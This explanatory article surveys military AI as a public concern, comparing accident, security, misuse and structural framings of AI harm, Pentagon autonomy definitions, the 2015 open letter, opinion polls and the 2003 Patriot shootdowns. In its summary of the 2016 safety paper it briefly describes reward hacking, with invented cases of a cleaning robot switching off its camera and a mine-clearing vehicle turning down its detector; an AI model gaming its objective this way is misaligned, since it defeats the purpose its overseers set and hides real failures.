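# Military AI as a public concern, and how it differs from AI accidents

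## Accidents, attacks and misuse: how harms from AI are sorted

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that once required human perception or judgement, such as steering a drone, recognising a vehicle in a video feed, sifting intelligence or proposing what to attack. For most of the past decade, the policy debate concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Since 2023, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the debate has widened to AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine have drawn particular attention to software that advises on targets.

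AI safety, the research field that studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, began with a different concern. One of its founding papers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), mentions military uses of AI in its first paragraph, then sets them aside to study accidents. That division seems natural for an office robot but less so for a weapon. A drone can kill people it shouldn't because its software failed, because an enemy interfered with it, because its owner wanted them dead, or because two armies each cut their checks to keep up with the other. Who could have prevented the deaths depends on the cause.

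### Accidents in the 2016 paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) opens with concerns raised by progress in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn tasks from data instead of following hand-written rules. These include privacy, security, fairness, economic effects, the military implications of autonomous systems, and longer-term worries about powerful AI. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, then strongly supported work on "privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy". This second list doesn't mention military implications, though they may have meant "policy" to cover them. Their paper focuses on accidents instead.

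"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make other errors in implementing machine learning. An objective function is the score that training pushes a system to maximise. The paper also gives a looser definition, in which a designer has some task in mind and the system built and deployed for it produces harmful and unexpected results. A well-built drone that goes astray because an enemy has jammed its radio fits the looser definition but not the stricter one, which ties the harm to a mistake in building the system. The stricter definition is therefore the useful one for telling accidents apart from attacks.

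Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong. The objective may be wrong, or it may be right but impractical to check often, or it may be right while the learning process goes wrong. They identified five research problems this way and illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The military counterparts in this list are invented.

- Negative side effects arise when the objective covers one task and gives no weight to anything else. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room. An interceptor that scores only for destroying rockets destroys one directly above a crowded market.
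- Reward hacking means that the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own camera. A mine-clearing vehicle that scores for every field without detected mines turns down its detector.
- Scalable oversight is the difficulty of supervising a system when each check costs too much. The robot should treat stray sweet wrappers and stray phones differently, but it cannot ask about every object. Military lawyers review a few hundred proposed strikes, and the software extrapolates from these to the thousands that no lawyer reads.
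- Safe exploration concerns systems that learn by trying things out, when some trials are irreversible. Experimenting with mops is fine until the robot puts a wet one into a power socket. A patrol drone that learns by trial how closely it may approach foreign aircraft could start a shooting incident on the way.
- Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Habits that work in an office may be dangerous in a factory. A recognition model that learned from desert footage gets its first images of a snow-covered village.

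All five problems apply fairly easily to weapons. So do two of the trends that Amodei and colleagues thought would make accidents matter more. One is the move to more complex environments, and battlefields are very complex. The other is growing autonomy, because a system with direct control over the world can do harm that people may not be able to correct or oversee. The definition of an accident therefore doesn't exclude accidents in war. In 2016, the military concern was separate from accidents because of the kind of military harm the researchers had in mind.

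### Security, abuse and the missing soldier

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six related problems near its end: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Security covers what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, and abuse covers how to prevent people from misusing such systems to attack or harm others. A footnote explains that a security problem involves an adversary attacking a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool face recognition. In a case of abuse, the adversary controls the system and attacks with it, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website. Most later writers call this misuse.

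Amodei and colleagues cited a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which had more than 20,000 signatures, both for the military concern in their introduction and for abuse in their closing list. The shared citation is weak evidence of what the six of them thought about war, but it groups the military problem with deliberate harms, such as those caused by the smart hacker, rather than with the five engineering problems.

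The footnote fits crime better than war. Everyone can regard a criminal as an adversary, and most people who pass a face recognition system at a border accept it as legitimate. In a war, each army is the other's adversary and weapons are partly meant to harm people, so "misuse to harm people" would include every successful strike. Deciding which harm is wrongful requires an outside standard. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, provides one by requiring armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Critics who want to ban autonomous weapons altogether apply a stricter standard.

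Later publications sort these harms differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses intent alone, assigning unintended behaviour to safety and deliberate attack to security. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, likewise puts attacks on AI and harmful uses of AI into one category and unintentional failures into another, on the grounds that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapters on malicious use cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but no section deals with autonomy in weapons.

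The old footnote is still useful for military cases, because the remedy depends on whether the AI system is the target of an attack or the means of carrying it out. An army has a strong reason to fix a weakness that lets an enemy deceive its drone, but if the army itself uses the drone against civilians, the pressure to stop has to come from outside the army.

### Harm that no one intends and no machine causes alone

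Some harms fit none of these boxes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual pair of accident and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, to the person who misused a technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed a structural perspective in addition, which asks how a technology changes the incentives of the people and states around it. Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables demanded fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent reading this helped to bring about a war that largely grew out of defensive decisions. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

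Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, it could weaken that confidence. Even a state with purely defensive aims might then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the fighting that followed might not involve any AI system.

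Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished structural risk from misuse and accidents by asking whose behaviour would have to change. Changing a malicious person's motives or access could greatly reduce the danger of misuse, and changing an engineer's care or competence could do the same for accidents. A risk is structural to the extent that changing any one agent's conduct would make little difference. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Work knew about the accident risk, but an army that knows about it can still judge that it must not be slower than its adversaries.

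The same incentives can produce what looks like a plain accident. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that later investigations found the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

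Raji and Dobbe (2024) discuss the same crash for a different purpose in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. This short workshop paper, which cites nothing later than 2020, tests three of the five problems against real cases. Uber's managers could check afterwards what their test drivers had been doing but rarely did, and the driver in Tempe had been looking at a phone. US crash investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The driver could have overridden it but did nothing, and the investigators listed overreliance on automation among the key causes.

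In a similar case, a cancer centre in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years on an advice tool built on IBM's Watson. The tool drew on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patient records. It could not keep up when a new drug changed lung cancer treatment, and the project ended before any doctor relied on it to treat a patient.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that sorting failures by the step in technical design where they arise misses much of what goes wrong once a system is in use: maintenance, supervision, training, and the power that deployers have over the people affected. Their few civilian cases were picked because they fit the argument, so they cannot show how common such failures are. The five problems also remain relevant, since the Tesla's failure to detect a white lorry against a bright sky looks much like distribution shift. But other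 things besides better detection could also have saved the driver, and the investigators emphasised those. The point applies with some force to armies, where the people around a weapon have ranks, orders and rules of engagement, and the people it endangers have no say in its deployment.

### How much the machine decides

Who can prevent a harm also depends on how much of the decision a person still makes. The most widely used terms for this come from the Pentagon, the US defence department (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the American policy on autonomy in weapons, describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that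 an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile, provided that a person chooses what to hit. These definitions date from January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update.

Many people prefer to speak of a loop of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches the two vocabularies:

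| Phrase | What the person does | The Pentagon's term |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | selects the target or the specific group of targets | semi-autonomous weapon |
| Human on the loop | watches, and can stop an attack that the weapon has begun | operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| Human out of the loop | activates the weapon and takes no further part | autonomous weapon |

The match is not quite exact, because the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2013) raised a more serious problem when the policy was new. A person on the loop may supervise a weapon so little that they are in effect out of the loop. The organisation therefore used the term "fully autonomous weapons" both for weapons with no human supervision and for those with such limited supervision.

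Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that states negotiating over autonomous weapons disagree about which functions define them. India, Japan and Singapore would count only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and they warn that a wider definition could include guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

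Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for not saying how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. This is only partly fair, since the glossary does rule out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. But it does not settle the article's own example, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against one particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether the commander selected those tanks.

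A weapon's category also depends on the orders governing its use, not just its engineering. Just Security describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and could apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Orders allowing the drones to attack without that decision would make them autonomous rather than semi-autonomous weapons, and orders can be changed faster than hardware.

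Targeting software falls outside this scheme. It proposes people or places to attack, but a person formally makes the decision, so a human is in the loop by definition. SIPRI and others call such programs AI-enabled decision support systems. The Pentagon's policy on weapon autonomy does not cover them because they are not themselves weapons. How much the person contributes depends on automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the tendency to trust the outputs of AI systems without enough scrutiny. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues, with speech systems in mind, wrote that systems that only output a recommendation typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". But an officer who approves a list of targets faster than anyone could check it has nearly handed the decision over to the software.

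### One bus, four explanations

Suppose a drone strikes a bus on a road near a front line and kills the civilians on board. The news report is the same in each of the following versions.

In the first case, the strike is an accident. The drone's recognition model learned from pictures taken in summer. It is January, the bus has luggage under a tarpaulin on its roof, and the model labels it a military lorry with high confidence. An operator has ten seconds to object and sees no reason to. The developers could have prevented this with winter images and with software that aborts the strike when a scene looks unfamiliar. The officials who approved the drone could also have prevented it, since Pentagon policy, for example, requires realistic testing and monitoring for changes in the operating environment. Raji and Dobbe would scrutinise the ten-second limit and whoever decided it was long enough.

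In the second version the recognition model works well and the strike is a security failure. The drone has orders to hit lorries at a supply depot, and its software is allowed to attack any large vehicle inside the depot's coordinates. An enemy unit broadcasts false satellite signals, known as spoofing, so that the drone computes a position several kilometres from its real one. The road with the bus on it now appears to lie inside the depot. Better training pictures might have helped a little, but the people best placed to prevent the strike were the engineers who could have made the drone compare its satellite position with the terrain below, and the testers who could have attacked it before an enemy did. The Pentagon glossary's definition of "failure" covers coding errors and human mistakes as well as jamming, spoofing and decoys. That breadth makes sense for an officer who must decide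 whether the drone is fit to fly, but it is less help in deciding whether to send for a data scientist or a specialist in electronic warfare.

In the third version, a commander wants to frighten the population out of the district and picks the bus because there are civilians in it. This is misuse, since the drone works perfectly. Every improvement from the first two versions makes the attack easier, because better recognition of buses and resistance to spoofing also help the drone find this one. Preventing such attacks depends on the superiors who give or withhold authority, the soldiers who can refuse, the courts that can punish, and the states and companies that decide who gets such drones. In a harder variant, two enemy officers are among forty passengers, and the commander knows about all of them. The commander foresees that the forty will die but does not want them to. Neither "accident"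 nor "misuse" describes this well, and the legal question is whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

In the structural version, both armies fly drones over the road. Each has found that a drone that waits for confirmation loses its target or gets shot down, so each has cut the wait from a minute to five seconds and treats anything large that moves after dark as military. The bus driver doesn't know this and sets out at night. The software correctly detects a large vehicle, and the operator approves the strike within five seconds, as the rules require. The passengers are killed, though no enemy interfered and nobody wanted to kill them. If one commander restores the full minute, that army loses drones while the other side's keep flying at five seconds, and a bus on that road is not much safer. A step that both armies take together, such as agreeing on a corridor for civilian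 traffic, would help, as would outside pressure on both.

Even in this last version, somebody approved the strike on the bus, and the law of armed conflict binds each side whatever the other does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's perspective therefore explains less about that single strike than about how often such strikes happen. The Pentagon's policy is to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and expressly not to the lowest possible level. The level of risk an army finds acceptable is likely to change with what its enemy is flying.

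## The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons

The open letter that Amodei and colleagues cited appeared on 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised it. According to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), the idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Governments had met in Geneva that April to discuss autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, who presented the letter with Russell, wanted to "help move the UN talks along" (Communications of the ACM, 2015).

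A day later, *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other signatories. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Asaro) lists some of the famous ones, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky. When the total stood at 20,171, the Future of Life Institute (2015) classed 2,981 signatories as AI or robotics researchers. People usually call it the AI researchers' letter, but about six in seven signatories were not AI or robotics researchers. The total has since grown to 34,378.

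### What the signatories wanted banned

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. Its example is an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

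The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This ban is narrower than their definition of autonomous weapons. The word "offensive" leaves room for defences such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, but they didn't explain where defence ends. A drone that patrols a border and shoots whoever crosses it could count as offensive or defensive. They also didn't define meaningful human control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives a fairly demanding version, in which a person must be able to understand what the system is doing, watch it in real time, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome.

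The signatories wrote that AI could make battlefields safer in many ways, especially for civilians, without creating new tools for killing people. They did not ask for an end to military AI.

### The forecast, eleven years on

The signatories wrote that AI had reached a point where deploying such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. The following year, Horowitz (2016) wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that autonomous weapons still did not generally exist. By 2026, according to Jungherr and colleagues, autonomous drones and ground robots had become an important part of Ukraine's defence against Russia. The forecast of feasibility was right, although machines called "autonomous" vary widely in how much they decide for themselves.

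The letter's forecast was late in one narrow sense, because the Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects enemy radar signals and dives into their source without further human input, already fitted the definition of an autonomous weapon. But the Harpy relies on its target transmitting a signal, which a person in a street doesn't do. The forecast was about cheap machines that can recognise people and vehicles.

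The signatories did not foresee how much of the later controversy would be about software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Their definition of autonomous weapons excludes such software, so a state could have accepted the whole ban and still used AI to choose most of its bombing targets.

### An argument about weapons that work

The signatories mentioned the effects on soldiers only briefly. They wrote that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the owner but also lowers the threshold for going to war. They thought the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one, and they argued in four steps.

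- Arms race: if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
- Cheap materials: unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them. They will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
- Spread: it is then only a matter of time before they reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators who want to control their populations and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The weapons would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group selectively.
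- Reputation: most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, have no interest in building weapons. If others do so, the public may turn against AI as a whole and lose its benefits.

None of this depends on a malfunction. If engineers perfected the quadcopter so that it never confused one person with another and no enemy could jam it, rival armies would want it more, and so would a dictator with a list of dissidents. An autonomous weapon also removes one of the older obstacles to a massacre, the need for soldiers who agree to carry it out. In the terms used for the bus, the arms race is a structural risk and the spread to warlords leads to misuse. Better training data and more testing would not reduce either risk. Only the worry about reputation could also come true through an accident, since a drone that killed a school class by mistake would surely cause a backlash. But the signatories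 compared AI weapons with chemical and biological ones, which repel people even when they work as intended.

The signatories offered no evidence that an arms race would be virtually inevitable, though Bob Work's remark about matching adversaries suggests how one might start. Their point that the materials are cheap and ordinary is hard to dispute, but it also weakens the case for a ban, because an armed group may be able to build its own weapons without waiting for a black market. A ban would then mainly restrain states, though it could still reduce the number of well-made, mass-produced weapons available for theft or resale.

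Cheap parts also make a ban difficult to verify. An inspector can look for stocks of nerve gas, but an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may be the same aircraft with different software. With a drone like Anduril's Altius, the only difference may be the orders its operators receive. A government that complied could not be sure that its rival had too, and the rival could switch to autonomous control within hours of war breaking out. Supporters of a ban can reply that some of the treaties the signatories cited as models have no inspectors. The conventions against biological weapons and blinding lasers rely largely on stigma and on the low value many armies place on such weapons. But the biological weapons treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret programme, and armies seem to value autonomous drones much more than blinding lasers.

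### Responsibility, dignity and the law-abiding machine

The wider campaign relies more on moral arguments. Its main organisation, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was a coalition of 172 groups in 65 countries by early 2021. One of its arguments concerns a "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Robert Sparrow described in 2007. Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for a military lorry because of the luggage on its roof, and kills the passengers. The programmers never imagined such a bus, and the commander sent out an approved drone in good faith. It seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control, and nobody can hold the drone responsible, because it is not a moral agent. On this argument, using the weapon is wrong if no one can answer for such deaths.

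*Algorithmic Aversion*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reviews replies to the objection that no one would be responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. One reply is that programmers decide how the weapon behaves and commanders decide when to use it, so both are accountable if they disregard the law of armed conflict. Another is that armies already spread responsibility up a chain of command, and an officer who failed to take the necessary precautions would be at fault whether using a drone or commanding a platoon. Some philosophers also doubt that a just war requires someone to be answerable for every death. These replies deal well with carelessness, but they don't address cases in which everyone was careful and the software still did something strange. Such cases become more common as weapons become harder to predict. Greater reliability would make them rarer, but there would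 still be no one to hold responsible when they happened.

According to the argument from dignity, it would be wrong for an autonomous weapon to kill someone even in a perfectly accurate strike on a lawful target. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued along these lines in 2012 and 2013. On this view, a machine cannot grasp the value of a human life or what it means to take one, and it treats the person it kills as a data point. The victim cannot appeal to its humanity, as they might with a soldier, who can look at someone and decide not to shoot.

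Critics reply that "dignity" is vague and that a victim may not care whether a human or a program chose the target. They add that human soldiers often fall short of the standard too. An artillery crew firing at coordinates 20 kilometres away doesn't see the people it may kill, so the argument seems to apply to much of ordinary warfare as well, unless its proponents can explain what makes software worse.

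The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and argues that machines might eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It can also combine data from more sensors than a person can, and it has no fear or anger. If Arkin is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and many people would think preventing those deaths matters more than how people are killed.

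Writing after a survey in 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka knew of no technology that could distinguish lawful from unlawful targets as well as human judgement can. Machine vision has improved since, but legal status often depends on conduct. A man with a rifle may be surrendering, for example, or guarding his sheep. Arkin's claim also depends on who owns the robot. An army that wants to obey the law might build a cautious robot, but a warlord would leave the caution out. The claim therefore addresses the fear of accidents fairly directly, but hardly addresses the fear of misuse expressed in the open letter.

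### What the answers depend on

Opinion polls have a legal role in this dispute. The Martens Clause, in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that a weapon most people reject violates the clause.

Their main evidence comes from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 20,505 adults online in 28 countries for the campaign in the winter of 2020–21. In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. (Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) gives 62% and nearly 19,000 people for the same survey.) Opposition was also 61% in 2018, up from 56% in 2017, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26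 Countries* (2019). India was the only country in the latest survey where supporters outnumbered opponents, with 56% in favour. However, the Indian sample, like those of nine other countries, was wealthier, more urban or more educated than the population.

Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. They learned from this that there was a moral problem, but not what the weapons were for or what the alternative would be. Among opponents, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% feared technical failures.

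A question about a ban produced even more agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) describes a YouGov survey in ten European countries that asked whether the respondent's country should "work towards an international ban". Swissinfo's *Poll: most Swiss support ban on killer robots* reported that 13% said no and 14% gave no view, which leaves nearly three quarters in favour. Saying yes to "work towards" a ban commits a respondent to little, and the question does not mention that other countries might refuse.

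Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm such opposition is. The experiment compared Americans given no context with others who read, for example, that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or be more effective than other weapons. Those given no context were mostly opposed, but support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a 2018 poll on a related question, cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), 30% supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were developing it too. The arms race pressure described in the open letter thus affects public opinion as well as defence ministries.

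The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, objected to this method. Carpenter argued that a question that primes people with military advantages can't measure their conscience, and that Horowitz had used only scenarios favourable to the weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that people were already opposed without any scenario, so the interesting test was whether favourable scenarios would change their views. Horowitz expected unfavourable scenarios to increase opposition. The experiment therefore shows that opinion can shift in a public debate, but not where it would settle after people had heard both sides.

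*Algorithmic Aversion* reports a more precise test, in which 999 Americans read in June 2022 about a UN-backed force planning to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target and an autonomous drone whose program picks it. With no information about errors, 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When both drones had the same stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When the piloted drone had a modestly higher risk, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies that roughly 60% of respondents chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and being killed by an autonomous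 one.

These results are in tension with the Ipsos answers, in which technical failure ranked well below the moral line. The experiment's format may explain part of the difference, since people had to choose one of two drones and could not reject the strike. But for many respondents, the moral line seems to include an assumption that machines make more mistakes. Another 300 Americans, who received no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risk affected people's views similarly in each country, and it did not matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. If the weapons become more accurate than soldiers,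 a campaign based on their errors could lose much of its public support.

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use brought a new round of American polls. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults in February for the Washington think tank ITIF, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In March, it polled another 2,200 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the results. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone the same month for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

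| Poll | What the question put to people | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% agree |
| ARI | Decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| ARI | AI weapons should "ever be allowed" to decide on their own to take a life in war | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI to select military targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |
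| ITIF | Researching and developing AI-controlled weapons, even if the US chooses not to deploy them | 71% agree |
| ITIF | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% support |

ARI asked the same people both questions. Human judgement is easy to endorse, and only 11% rejected it, yet 29% would sometimes let a weapon decide alone. At least 4% must have agreed with both statements. They may not have been confused, because the word "ever" can make people think of exceptions, such as a missile that arrives too fast for anyone to react. Quinnipiac's question doesn't mention human control, so it could describe either a weapon that attacks by itself or a program that gives an officer a list. ITIF's question about research reminds people that enemies might use such weapons against the United States, which probably helps to explain the 71%.

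Opinions were less firm on who should set the limits. ITIF found that 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while 29% would require full access for the military. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When ARI asked what the government should do with a company that refused such uses, 41% said it should negotiate and 31% weren't sure.

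In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. People in every country rated a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate. Even so, its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. The earlier Ipsos survey included seven of the nine countries, and opponents outnumbered supporters in all seven. The surveys were five years apart, with a large war in Europe in between, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. But the wording did differ a good deal. The 2026 question described an AI-controlled "defense system" attacking "enemy units" and didn't mention morality or the United Nations.

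People who thought AI beneficial in general were much more likely to accept its military uses. Moral objections to lethal autonomy reduced support for the fully autonomous weapon but had almost no effect on support for the six uses taken together. People who see AI as dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. People who regard AI as powerful and dangerous may not want their own army to be without it, but the survey could not test this explanation. The open letter was meant to turn fear of an arms race into support for a ban, but that fear can also persuade people to join the race.

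## Patriot missile accidents in 2003 and the American rule on weapon autonomy

The signatories of the 2015 open letter worried about weapons that work as intended, but weapons can also cause accidents. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, the American Patriot air defence system worked well against Iraqi missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, a computer classifies them and launchers fire interceptor missiles. The deaths were unintended, and no enemy had interfered with the system. British and American investigators published enough about the causes to compare them with the accident problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016).

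### A British jet over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol assigned by the computer appeared on their radar. It indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was flying directly towards them.

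The computer labeled the object based on its flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met these criteria as it started its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

"Identification friend or foe" (IFF) should also have protected the jet. In this system, a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent a signal in the encrypted form, Mode 4, and got no reply, which the software treated as further evidence of a hostile missile. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had found the IFF working before engine start, but there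 was no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. A power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too, though the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. This crew's training had focused on generic threats and covered little about Iraqi weapons or how to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

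The crew also had little outside information, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had known more about what was in the airspace. The planners who wrote the procedures for flying home had not allowed for the location of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles.

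Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, ran its own investigation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, the device that sends the IFF reply, and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had followed procedures, but it listed the rules of engagement among the causes because they were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified as a missile.

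### Two batteries make the same mistake

On 2 April, ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18, a US Navy fighter, back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala in central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence command centre, where staff wrongly labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the jet, and its crew concluded that a missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking the same hostile missile. The command centre ordered two missiles fired, which shot down the jet and killed White.

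Central Command's summary did not explain why the crews mistook a plane for a faster missile, and the Post gives no figure for how long they had to decide. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but gives no details. Central Command saw no grounds for disciplinary action.

The operators' growing confidence would have been reasonable if the two batteries' errors had been independent. Suppose each battery mistakes a friendly jet for a missile once in a thousand passes. If the errors are independent, both batteries will be wrong about the same jet only once in a million passes, so a second report is very strong evidence. But if the errors have a shared cause, such as the same classification rules or the jet's silent transponder, the second battery will repeat the first one's mistake nearly every time, and its report will add almost no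 evidence. The public findings don't establish which of these applied near Karbala, but the two batteries belonged to the same weapon system and were tracking the same jet.

A person decided to fire in both shootdowns, but this was not much of a safeguard because the people deciding had little information besides the system's output.

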